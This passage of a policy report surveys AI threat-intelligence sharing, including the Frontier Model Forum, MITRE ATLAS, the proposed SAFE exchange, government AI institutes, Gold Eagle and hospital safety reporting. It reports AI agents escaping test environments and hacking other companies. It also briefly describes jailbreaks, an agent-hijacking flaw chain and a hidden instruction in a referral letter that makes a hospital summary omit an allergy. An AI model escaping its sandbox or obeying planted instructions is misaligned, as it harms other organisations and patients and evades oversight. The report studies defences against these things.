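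Some of this secrecy is sensible, because details of the channel would help someone break into it. Rules about roles, retention and penalties are much less sensitive. The European Central Bank publishes the rulebook of CIISI-EU, whose members also share information that attackers would want.

### The first year's results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak repository is more useful than a single warning because a developer can test a new model against the whole collection before releasing it. OpenAI has confirmed that it shares information about distillation attacks through the Forum, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*.

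The most specific result concerns dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. A question about how a virus escapes the immune system might come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack. Refusing all such questions makes a model useless to the researcher, but answering them all may help the attacker. The FMF used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to prompts with biological or cyber risks, along with datasets for testing models. This could stop people from taking a refused question to the most lenient developer, which warnings about individual attackers can't do.

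The FMF said it would share more about these resources later in 2026. At the end of July, the May brief was still the latest item on information sharing on its publications page. That brief called the first year's results "promising" and said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Some of the material may never become public, because the FMF considers it too dangerous to release.

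The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". It was relying on the original announcement from March 2025. The February update has since shown what sort of material members exchange, but not how much they exchange or how often anyone acts on it, so most of the criticism stands.

A few annual figures would help outsiders judge the scheme.

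| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Reports in each category | Whether members share threats and capabilities or mostly swap jailbreaks |
| Number of members that contributed, and the largest one's share | Whether the scheme depends on one company |
| Share of reports that were new to at least one recipient | Whether pooling adds anything |
| Typical time from discovery to receipt, and from receipt to a fix | Whether warnings arrive in time and recipients act on them |
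| Fixes and account bans that followed from a report | Whether sharing changes what members do |

A total alone would reveal little. A repository of 1,000 jailbreaks might contain only 20 techniques, each reworded 50 times. The 2024 total for CISA's AIS feed was misleading in a similar way, because one platform supplied most of it. The third figure and the last are the most informative but also the hardest to collect, since recipients would have to report what they already knew and what they did.

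Trackers of public incidents do publish totals. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives figures of 1,140 incidents for the AI Incident Database, a research project, and an average of about 330 new reports a month for a mostly automated tracker run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Publishing totals is easier for these trackers because the incidents they list are already public. But yearly totals for a whole consortium would also give attackers almost no useful information.

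### Plans to expand

The FMF's first priority for expansion is a trial with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to set up channels with governments and make its methods compatible with new incident-reporting systems. In June 2026, Meserole still described a scheme among six members.

Meserole, who runs the FMF, told a congressional subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. He pointed out that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government. The FMF would benefit from this advice, but the slow progress of the official AI-ISAC supports it.

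Hersman sees a larger gap, writing that government and industry have no established mechanism for sharing information about biological threats, and that much of what governments know about the people who might use biological weapons is highly classified. The FMF's agreement covers biological risks, but only among developers. FMF members can therefore compare their models' capabilities but may still know little about who is trying to exploit them.

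Adding governments to the channel could make members less candid. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman concludes that little trust remains between the two sides and argues for closer ties. A developer might instead decide not to report its next jailbreak through any channel that officials can read. The FMF could reduce this risk by giving governments combined findings from several members rather than individual reports.

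### MITRE's incident sharing and the private AI-ISAC

MITRE, a US non-profit that also runs the standard catalogue of software flaws, accepts reports of AI incidents from almost anyone. It launched the first version of its AI Incident Sharing website in September 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 partners, including banks, security companies, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and the financial industry's FS-ISAC. Microsoft is the only partner that also belongs to the FMF.

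Anyone can submit an incident through the public site. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for a trusted group that receives anonymised reports from others. This is a milder incentive than the Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum daily contribution, and it suits hospitals better. The form has few required fields, and MITRE removes identifying details to protect contributors' reputations, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024).

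A useful incident report describes the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. MITRE based its format on STIX, so security teams can handle an AI incident with software they already use for other threats.

MITRE also publishes case studies in ATLAS, its public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. One concerns Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many machines. Its developers disputed whether the lack of an access check was a flaw or a feature, so security scans did not look for it. Attackers exploited it for seven months to steal data and computing power, and the hijacked machines and computing time cost users an estimated sum close to $1 billion. An incident like this would fit poorly into the FMF's categories, because the weakness was in software around the models. Many of the companies that could learn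 from it use AI but do not develop it.

ATLAS is active. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe monthly updates, new ways to submit material, more than 20 new case studies and a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident. They don't say how many confidential incident reports MITRE has received. The case studies may come mostly from public sources and partners' own research, so they are weak evidence that companies use the confidential channel.

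The private AI-ISAC is harder to assess. The International Association of Certified ISAOs, an umbrella body for information-sharing organisations, launched it at the Kennedy Space Center in October 2025. It appears to have no connection with the AI-ISAC in the US government's action plan beyond the shared name; its launch announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), mentions none. Its stated aims are to bring together government, industry and researchers, and to monitor threats around the clock in areas including AI, undersea infrastructure and space.

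The announcement named an executive director and two speakers for a free webinar, but no members. An AI developer would need to know who else belongs before sending the centre anything sensitive. The announcement also did not describe what contributors would submit or how the centre would check it, and it is unclear how active the centre has been since.

### SAFE, a proposed exchange for failures of AI agents

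The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a new body, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026. The alliance was then a week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

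The proposal followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Members would have to report an agent that gets into another organisation's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that something is wrong. This would apply even if the agent mistook the target for a simulation.

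According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

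In its May brief, the FMF warned that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company has already found the cause. SAFE's stages largely avoid this problem because the first report is due early and the repairs come later. SAFE would also have members preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. An Nvidia executive compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder.

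Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that these would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails. He added that such behaviour often leaves no flaw to patch and no signature to search for. In those cases, SAFE could at best find patterns across many reports and recommend controls, so it would need many contributors.

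SAFE may struggle to get the most important incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents, do not belong to the alliance, and Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, noted that Google was missing too. The draft also has no safe harbour, so a company that reports an incident gets no formal legal protection. Nvidia's deputy security chief said there had been "very little pushback", but it is easy for companies to support a draft before they have to report anything under it. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still presents SAFE as a request for comments, so it is not yet a working exchange.

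| | FMF | MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Private AI-ISAC | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Incidents in AI systems that organisations are using | AI and other security threats, and defences against them | Incidents and near misses involving AI agents |
| From whom | Six developers | Anyone | Government, industry and researchers, by its own description | Developers, users, cloud companies, researchers and others that join |
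| In what form | Not public | A short web form; anonymised data based on STIX | Not public | Confidential reports in stages, with preserved evidence |
| Status | Active | ATLAS active in May 2026; number of incident reports not public | Launched October 2025; later activity unclear | Draft |

### Candour, coverage and independence

A small consortium of developers can share material that would be too dangerous to share in a larger group. One developer can send another the full prompt for a working jailbreak, and the recipient will probably know how to test a fix. MITRE's reports go to a more mixed audience, so they have to leave out more. FMF members also have some reason to be discreet about each other's failures, because they may soon have to report their own. Both conditions plausibly make members more candid, but the FMF has published nothing that would test this.

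A more obvious problem is that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has only six members, so an attacker banned by all of them can still go to other developers. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that the company systematically shares incident data with others. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also outside the FMF, though they have to report some misuse to their own authorities.

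Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that independent researchers have no legal protection when they test AI systems and no infrastructure for reporting flaws to everyone affected. It proposes a standard report form and a central organisation to sort the reports and coordinate the response. The FMF could receive such reports without making the researchers members, though it would need staff to check the reports and a way to reply.

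A body cannot easily be independent when its members supply its information, fund it and report its results. None of the six members has much reason to reveal that another member's safeguards failed, or that one member reads everything without contributing. SAFE's draft calls for independent governance that no vendor controls, which would help if the alliance can maintain it while relying on Nvidia and a few others to get started. The FMF could get some of the same benefit by letting an outside reviewer read its records in confidence and publish the totals. Inspectors general do this for AIS, and their counts showed a fall in participation that CISA had little reason to publicize.

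## Government AI institutes and clearinghouses

A government body doesn't need funding from AI developers, so it can avoid the Frontier Model Forum's financial dependence on its members. But a developer that reports a weakness to a government may be reporting it to its own regulator.

### What governments add, and why companies are wary of them

An intelligence agency that has intercepted messages from the people behind the thirty phishing accounts at Company A may know who employs them and which hospital they plan to target next. The agency can't publish this without revealing how it found out, but it could brief Company A's staff if they hold security clearances. Governments can also seize servers and arrest people, whereas a developer can do little more than ban accounts and sue. Taxes can pay for participants that can't afford a subscription, such as rural hospitals.

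The same powers discourage companies from reporting. A report about a weakness could start an investigation, or become public when a journalist requests it under a freedom-of-information law. For example, a bank might expect to save $50,000 by reporting a flaw and getting help with it, but to lose $5 million if a regulator used the report against it. Reporting is worthwhile only if the bank thinks the chance of that is below

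50,000 / 5,000,000 = 1%.

A vague assurance from officials probably won't get a cautious lawyer below 1%.

A government may also want to use a flaw itself. The US has a formal process for deciding which software flaws to keep secret for its hacking operations. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that this process must change because of the number of flaws AI is about to uncover. Somebody who reports a flaw to get it fixed would want a written promise that no agency will leave it unfixed for its own use. The US government's decision in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models over a jailbreak is also unlikely to have reassured developers.

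One remedy is to keep the body that receives reports separate from those that enforce the law. The British and American AI institutes come closest to this because neither is a regulator.

### What the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI receive and pass on

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science ministry, and CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Developers mainly give the two institutes access to models rather than reports about attackers. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test major new models before and after release. CAISI gives the companies feedback on safety and works with its British counterpart. The UK institute also relies on voluntary access. In July 2025 OpenAI and the British government agreed to expand a programme through which the company shares technical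 information with the institute.

An institute with this access can find weaknesses that nobody has reported. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its safeguards, and one jailbreak they found led the company to restructure part of its defences.

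The institutes send detailed findings like these to the developer concerned and tell the public much less. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined results from more than 30 models without identifying them. The institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. CAISI published more specific results when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025, including how often they obeyed malicious instructions. Anyone could download those models, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation and had no private access to lose.

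It is less clear how often a weakness found in one company's model leads to a warning for the others. An institute is well placed to give one. If a jailbreak works on Company A's model, the institute can try it on Company B's and, if it works there too, tell B without revealing that A had the same weakness. If B's model isn't vulnerable, B never needs to see the jailbreak. A body like the FMF can't run these tests without access to the models.

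CAISI may be losing some of this role. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified process for testing the most capable models. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) are jointly responsible for setting it up, without CAISI. Developers can still choose whether to give access before release, but they may be less candid when an intelligence agency helps run the testing than they would be with a standards agency.

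Developers can also share information with government in other ways. SC Media reports that Anthropic has committed to giving federal officials advance access to some of its threat-intelligence material. This would resemble the sharing in the phishing example more than model testing does, because it concerns people already misusing a model.

### Sharing among national institutes

The UK and US institutes know much more about frontier models than institutes in countries without a leading developer. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for what the two should pass to the international network of institutes that formed in November 2024.

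Under the proposal, the institute first identifies information that would build trust, help other institutes do their work or bring countries closer to agreement if shared. It then considers whether the information may be proprietary or sensitive, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked.

| Level | Risk from sharing | Example | What the institute does |
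|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Low | A definition of what counts as an AI incident | Shares it by default |
| "Gray area" | Unclear | A detailed method for testing whether a model has a dangerous ability | Decides case by case |
| "High trust" | High | A detailed report of a cyberattack on a leading AI developer | Withholds it from the network, but may share it with a trusted ally |

The testing method is in the gray area because it might also show an attacker how to bring out the ability. A developer's test results are "high trust" before it releases the model, because a leak would help competitors, but move to the gray area after the release.

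Much AI threat intelligence would belong in the most restricted level. A working jailbreak for a leading model is both sensitive and dangerous if it leaks, so the UK institute would do better to send it to CAISI than to the whole network. A general description of the technique might be safe to share with every member, and Thurnherr allows for sharing less detailed incident reports. An institute would apply Thurnherr's levels before any Traffic Light Protocol label, because the levels help it decide whether to share the information at all.

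Thurnherr calls the framework provisional, and its categories are broad enough that two officials could easily put the same document at different levels. The framework also depends on institutes needing developers' goodwill. If governments gave institutes the power to demand information, a developer could no longer punish a careless institute by withholding it, and the case for caution in sharing would rest more on security. Even if nothing leaked, institutes that shared everything might all use the same methods and miss the same problem.

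At its first meeting, the network's members committed to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". Since then they have run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise on whether AI agents leak sensitive data or help with fraud and cyberattacks. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name describes the work fairly well. Agreeing on how to measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks is useful, but it doesn't give developers a way to warn a company in another country that banned users are moving to its service.

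### Software flaws found by AI and threats to AI systems

Several new US bodies have "AI" in their descriptions but deal mostly with ordinary software. AI models have become very good at finding software flaws, and the resulting reports are overwhelming software maintainers. Flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, such as a hospital's scheduling system, have little in common with flaws in AI models.

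| Problem | Example | Who can fix it | US government channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw found by AI | A model finds a bug in a code library that hospitals use | The library's maintainers write a patch, and hospitals install it | Gold Eagle |
| A flaw in an AI model | A jailbreak makes a chatbot write malware | The model's developer | CAISI, for developers that work with it; perhaps the planned AI-ISAC |
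| Misuse of an AI model | Thirty accounts write phishing emails | Developers ban the accounts, and the hospital blocks the emails | Ordinary cybercrime reporting; perhaps the planned AI-ISAC |

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. Ray's missing access check, for example, was a flaw in ordinary software, though the victims were running AI. CERT/CC, the coordination centre that handles some of Gold Eagle's reports, also published a notice in April 2025 about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. It usually keeps a flaw quiet until the vendor releases a patch, but a developer may never be able to patch a jailbreak completely.

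### The federal AI-ISAC

The AI-ISAC proposed in the July 2025 action plan would be the best fit for threats to AI systems. Nextgov describes it as a formal channel for companies and agencies to quickly exchange AI-related threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports. It could in principle receive information on both the jailbreak and the phishing accounts.

In February 2026 it was still only a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options, according to Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA. Officials wanted to avoid duplicating private sharing groups and had not decided how government and industry would divide leadership. Both concerns are reasonable given IT-ISAC's objections and the FMF's existing agreement, but officials could have started working on them the previous July. The government has not announced a launch since February.

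Staff cuts at CISA have probably made it harder to share threat intelligence with the agency. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said that companies found it harder to know whom to share it with there. The Brennan Center says CISA's staff has shrunk by a third. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen has insisted that CISA is ready to play a leading role in AI security. But more than a thousand people have left, including experts on AI security.

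### Gold Eagle

While the AI-ISAC was still pending, the government set up Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws, in six weeks. Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA, CISA and others. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July and said it was already taking in and prioritising flaws.

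#### What goes in, who ranks it and what comes out

Suppose a researcher using an AI model finds a bug in the hospital example's code library that would let an attacker read patients' appointments. She can report it through VINCE, a web platform that CERT/CC runs at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone would be able to use VINCE to report flaws to Gold Eagle.

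Accounts of this first step differ. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that gathers AI-generated reports and sends only some of them to VINCE. A CISA fact sheet of 14 August seems to support this account, since it describes Gold Eagle as software that receives, validates and deduplicates reports. Perhaps AI companies submit large batches through one channel and individual researchers submit reports through another.

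According to the Software Engineering Institute, VINCE will use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC's staff, who then decide whether to coordinate a fix. CERT/CC and CISA already share a ranking method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which produces a decision instead of a numerical score. In CISA's version, an analyst considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control it would give, and how much harm it could do to essential services and the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from watching the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible.

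The appointments bug might rank fairly low if nobody is exploiting it. It would move up if criminals started using it against hospitals, and officials may learn of such attacks before the library's maintainers do. By late July, the administration had not explained how Gold Eagle itself would rank bugs.

If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the maintainers privately and gives them time to write a patch. It then publishes a notice so that hospitals know to install it. The White House also promises "prioritized and actionable" information for defenders in government and industry. This stage has the most support from outside experts. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is an important job for government. Officials could suggest other ways to protect hospital equipment that can't be patched.

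#### Who is in charge

According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. SC Media reported that, at the launch, the administration didn't specify which agency would oversee daily operations or how the clearinghouse would fit with CISA's existing programmes. CISA has since said that it is helping to run Gold Eagle, but that leaves unclear who decides when the agencies disagree.

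Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross may well disagree. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between them a month before the launch. According to the article, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response to AI, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, argues that the Treasury has no experience coordinating fixes and no relationships with the people who find and repair flaws. The case for the Treasury is that it knows the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. Those relationships help with recruiting banks but are less useful to volunteers who maintain a code library, and Gold Eagle is supposed to concentrate on open-source software. A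 practical solution may be for CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes since 1988, to do most of the work while the Treasury remains nominally in charge.

#### Protecting reports and the people who send them

A database of unpatched flaws is an attractive target. Moussouris asks why a hacker would attack more than a thousand software projects separately when one break-in could yield all their bugs. At the launch, officials had not explained how they would protect sensitive data. This part of Gold Eagle is at least not new, because VINCE has operated since 2020, but a break-in could expose more flaws as VINCE receives more reports.

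Choosing Carnegie Mellon's institute gives contributors some protection from competitors, because it is a federally funded research centre that must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies. K&L Gates points out that the government created this type of organisation partly to hold companies' sensitive information. But such a centre must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, in this case the Pentagon, and a software company may be much less willing to reveal a flaw in its product to the military than to university staff.

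Another reason for banks to hesitate is that contributing could expose them to regulators or lawsuits, as a cybersecurity lawyer warns in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). A national bank that reports a serious flaw in its own systems would be sending it to the Treasury, which houses the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

K&L Gates says that protection exists, but companies have to check that they qualify. The main source of protection is the 2015 Act, which was due to expire in December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Lawyers can't assume that sending a report to a university platform counts as sharing it with the federal government under that law. A separate programme for protected infrastructure information limits how regulators can use the information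 it accepts. A company could use that programme, or it could leave out its name and report only a flaw in software that many others also use. Leaving out the name works for the hospital library, but not for a system that only one bank has, because the system would identify the bank.

Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting industry to take part could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges. The White House hasn't named the companies involved, although Anthropic has said it will join.

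The Internet Governance Project (2026) objected more broadly before the launch that a state clearinghouse would let officials see companies' proprietary algorithms and model weights. It prefers a decentralised approach, with researchers reporting flaws directly to whoever can fix them. The concern about weights looks overstated for Gold Eagle, because a company can report a bug in a library without revealing anything about the model that found it. The concern applies better to the classified testing process, in which the government looks at the models themselves.

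#### Limited capacity to fix flaws

Moussouris also says that CERT/CC doesn't have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose 500 reports arrive each week and the analysts can handle 200. After ten weeks, 3,000 reports are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait

3,000 / 200 = 15 weeks.

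If software halves the number of reports reaching the analysts by removing duplicates and false alarms, only 500 are waiting after ten weeks, and the delay is two and a half weeks. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why automated sorting could matter more than hiring a few extra people. The backlog is also a security risk, because every report in the queue describes an unpatched flaw that a thief could use.

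The administration wants to address the shortage with automated sorting, and there is some reason to think this could help. Moussouris herself thinks that checking reports, merging duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if Gold Eagle did it well. Lorenc considers the checking less urgent because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI's mistakes.

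Even with sorting and extra analysts, software companies and open-source developers, many of them volunteers, would still have to write the patches. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order them. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant said that patches lagged behind working attacks by an average of seven days. If maintainers waited for a clearinghouse that took one week to review a report, that gap would double, so the researcher in the hospital example should probably also tell the maintainers directly.

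Most researchers already do this, and Lorenc expects them to continue. He sees the clearinghouse as a place for flaws that need national coordination. Private schemes also do some of the same work. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard runs Athena with partners that include Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, thinks the private sector is doing well enough for the government to stay out, and that CISA should get its staff and partnerships back.

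The government could still do things that private schemes can't, such as stopping its own agencies from scanning the same programs and using intelligence about foreign hackers to decide which flaws are urgent. Moussouris recommends recording a baseline now, since otherwise nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped. A good first measure would be the typical time from report to patch, compared with the time for similar flaws that never went through the clearinghouse.

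### ANCHOR-CI

CISA's new advisory council, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), gives officials and companies somewhere to discuss threats. It replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security terminated in March 2025, according to an archived notice on CISA's CIPAC page. Infrastructure companies then went about sixteen months without a formal replacement.

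CyberScoop reported that the department's notice, due for publication on 1 July 2026, describes four types of council. Some cover the official infrastructure sectors, such as water and energy, and others cover particular industries or regions. The fourth type brings sectors together to deal with emerging threats, including cyberattacks and newly discovered software flaws, and seems the best suited to discussing attacks by AI agents. CISA will appoint the members from industry, trade associations, state and local governments and elsewhere.

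According to ExecutiveGov, ANCHOR-CI gives the department structured advice and provides a framework for sharing information. A hospital association could use a meeting to explain why its members ignore government warnings, for example because the warnings arrive in a format that small hospitals can't read. It would not use the council to get a list of phishing domains to other hospitals within an hour.

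Key meetings will be exempt from public transparency laws, under a different arrangement from CIPAC's. Closed meetings let a power company describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the government acts on the advice.

Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, the information-sharing body for water companies, expressed concern in its *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* about the lack of liability protections and the limited terms. She still hoped the council would restore the cooperation that CIPAC once produced. The department has authorised ANCHOR-CI for two years and can extend it, but after what happened to CIPAC, companies have some reason to wonder whether the officials they get to know will still be there in 2028.

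### The White House AI task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force, which he calls the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named at its creation were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

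Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. Trump didn't say what powers it would have. Clayton said he expected oversight to develop through discussion, and compared it to how financial companies worked out risk models with their regulators, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

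The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that should end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control and accountability of models. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describes 120 days as short for such difficult questions.

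The task force discussed information sharing at its meeting on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. These standards could cover threats to AI systems and failures of AI agents, which Gold Eagle largely leaves out. Members also discussed how to ease infrastructure companies' fear of legal consequences.

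Recent incidents support the case for reporting standards. According to Reuters, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' escapes from test environments weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. A system that relies on voluntary reports from developers would have missed those cases, at least at first.

The FTC chairman's place on the task force may make companies nervous about the system he is helping to design, because the FTC enforces competition and consumer-protection law. His presence could also help, since he can say what the FTC would and wouldn't do with a report. An administration can tell its own prosecutors and regulators not to use reports against the companies that send them, but the next administration could reverse that. It also can't stop a bank's customers from suing. Binding private litigants and future officials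 would require legislation, and Clayton has said that the task force will consider what Congress might do.

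## Health bodies that collect AI safety reports

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 (the Patient Safety Act) lets a hospital report a mistake in confidence, and a patient who sues usually can't obtain the report. The Act also covers mistakes that involve AI, although Congress passed it long before hospitals used AI to write up appointments.

Health needs its own intermediaries partly because much of the harm involves no attacker. When an AI tool misses a haemorrhage on a brain scan, there is no account to ban or domain to block. The evidence is in the patient's medical record, which privacy law protects and most ISAC analysts couldn't interpret. A hospital that records exactly what went wrong may also be creating evidence for a malpractice suit against itself.

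| Kind of report | Example | Who might notice | Where it can go in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a health system | The payroll phishing emails steal hospital passwords | Security staff | Health-ISAC |
| Clinical error involving AI | A scan-reading tool misses a haemorrhage | Clinicians | A Patient Safety Organization; the non-profit ECRI; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it regulates the tool |
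| Harm to a chatbot user | A general chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves | Relatives, a doctor or the developer | The developer; perhaps ECRI, if a clinician reports it |

Health-ISAC, the health sector's ISAC, could share the payroll domain much as a bank's ISAC would. But a hospital can't always tell an attack from an error. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the hospital's AI summary of the letter then leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. The ward would probably treat this as a software fault. If the report goes only to a safety body, security teams at other hospitals won't know to look for similar letters. The Patient Safety Act allows the disclosure of reports that identify nobody, so the safety body could send Health-ISAC a version without identifying details.

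### A clinical error's route through a Patient Safety Organization

A Patient Safety Organization (PSO) analyses safety reports for hospitals and other care providers. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), keeps the official list of PSOs. The list had 108 in 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG). Insurers, regulators and accreditation bodies can't be PSOs, so a hospital doesn't have to report safety problems to an organisation that pays or inspects it.

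Suppose a vendor updates its scan-reading tool, and two weeks later the tool misses a small haemorrhage. A tired radiologist agrees with the tool, and the patient gets worse overnight.

A report begins in the hospital's own incident system, where somebody has to mention that AI was involved. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary reporting process, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team work with the people responsible for the tool. The reviewer records the cause, the severity and the fix, even if nobody was hurt.

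The hospital then sends its analysis to the PSO. It doesn't need the patient's permission, because the law treats safety work as part of running a health service, according to the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008). The PSO must tell the hospital if it learns of any improper disclosure of the patient's information.

#### What the privilege covers

The analysis is now "patient safety work product", material that a provider prepares for a patient safety organization (PSO) and sends to it. With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain it through a subpoena or the exchange of evidence before a trial. This privilege does not cover the scan, the medical record or the bill. The patient's lawyer can therefore hire an expert to find the haemorrhage on the scan, but can't read the hospital's conclusion that the tool began missing haemorrhages after the update.

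Patient-safety advocates told the inspectors that some hospitals may be abusing this privilege by reporting events to a PSO just to keep them from families. The concern is more serious when AI is involved because, as Joyce and colleagues point out, patients mostly can't see the AI tools used in their care. If the medical record doesn't mention the tool either, the privileged analysis may be the only document that mentions it. Hospitals could largely solve this by noting the tool and its version in the record.

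#### What the PSO can learn by pooling

At one hospital, a missed haemorrhage looks like bad luck. The typical PSO that serves hospitals works with 47 of them. If they all use this tool, and the update causes two misses a year at each, there are 94 cases to find. Hospitals fail to capture about half of the events that harm patients, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. If staff also mention AI in only a third of the cases they do capture, the PSO receives about

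94 × 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 16 reports.

The figures of two misses and one-third are invented, but sixteen reports about one tool would be hard to ignore. The reports would need to include the tool's name and version. Otherwise, the PSO would have what looked like sixteen unrelated mistakes by radiologists.

#### Removing names

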